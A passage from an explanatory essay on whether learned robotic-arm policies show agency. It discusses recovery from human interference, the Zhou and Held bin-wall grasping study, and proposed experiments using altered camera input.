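The researchers also interfered with the arms as they worked, moving objects and, in some demonstrations, forcing a gripper open so that it lost its object. The arm then grasped the object again and carried on with the job. The taught-path robot would have continued to the next recorded position with an empty gripper.

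Nobody wrote a rule telling the arm to pick up an object it had dropped, but the recovery may not have been new to the policy. An arm that practises for two hours will drop things, and people tended to take over when something had gone wrong, so their corrections may well have included recoveries. Anyone calling the second grasp original would have to search the training record for similar grasps, as with Betty's hook. The 100 per cent success rates come from the ordinary trials and don't measure how often the arms recovered from deliberate interference.

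The comparison with the policy trained only by imitation is more informative. Both policies learned from people, but the one that also learned from the results of its own attempts did far better. Learning from its own results also makes it the better candidate for agency under Butlin's definition. But training had ended before the tests, so the recoveries came from a fixed policy.

### A movement that nobody demonstrated

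An older experiment used no human demonstrations. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), Wenxuan Zhou and David Held studied objects positioned in a bin so that the gripper can't reach the right place to hold them. A person might have the same trouble with a large book lying flat on a table, because their fingers can't get underneath it and it is too wide to grip across the top.

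Zhou and Held used reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation, rewarding it for reaching the required grasp. The policy learned to tip the object up by pushing it against the wall of the bin, then grasp it from the newly exposed side, although the reward had no separate term for using the wall. On a real arm, without further training, the policy succeeded 78 per cent of the time with objects of various sizes, weights and shapes.

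This is close to the imagined bin robot that pushes parts into the open, although here the robot uses the wall to help. The movement was new in the sense that nobody programmed or demonstrated it, but the robot didn't work it out when it first handled a real object. The simulated bin had a wall, and the policy had used it in many attempts before it controlled the real arm. The researchers already knew that a simple gripper can do more if it pushes things against nearby surfaces.

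The push is still better evidence of behaviour guided by the robot's own states than any of the three deaths. Williams's death depended on where he was standing, and a vehicle with no information about him would have made the same trip if the racks had been empty. A successful push must suit the object's position, and the next grasp must suit how the object has tipped. A fixed recording could do this once by luck, but would not succeed in most attempts with different objects.

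An experimenter could go further by removing the wall. If the arm pushed the object towards where the wall had been and then tried to grasp it as usual, it would seem to have learned a sequence of movements that happened to work in bins. If it had no training on edges but pushed the object to the edge of a table and gripped the part that stuck out, there would be a much stronger case that it was using information about how objects move.

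A researcher could also test the robot with false information, for example by altering the camera image so that a dropped USB stick appeared 3 cm to the left of its real position. If the arm reached 3 cm too far to the left, and corrected itself once the image was accurate again, the error would show that a state carrying information about the stick's position was guiding the reach. This failure would be more informative than another success, because the researcher could have predicted its direction and size.
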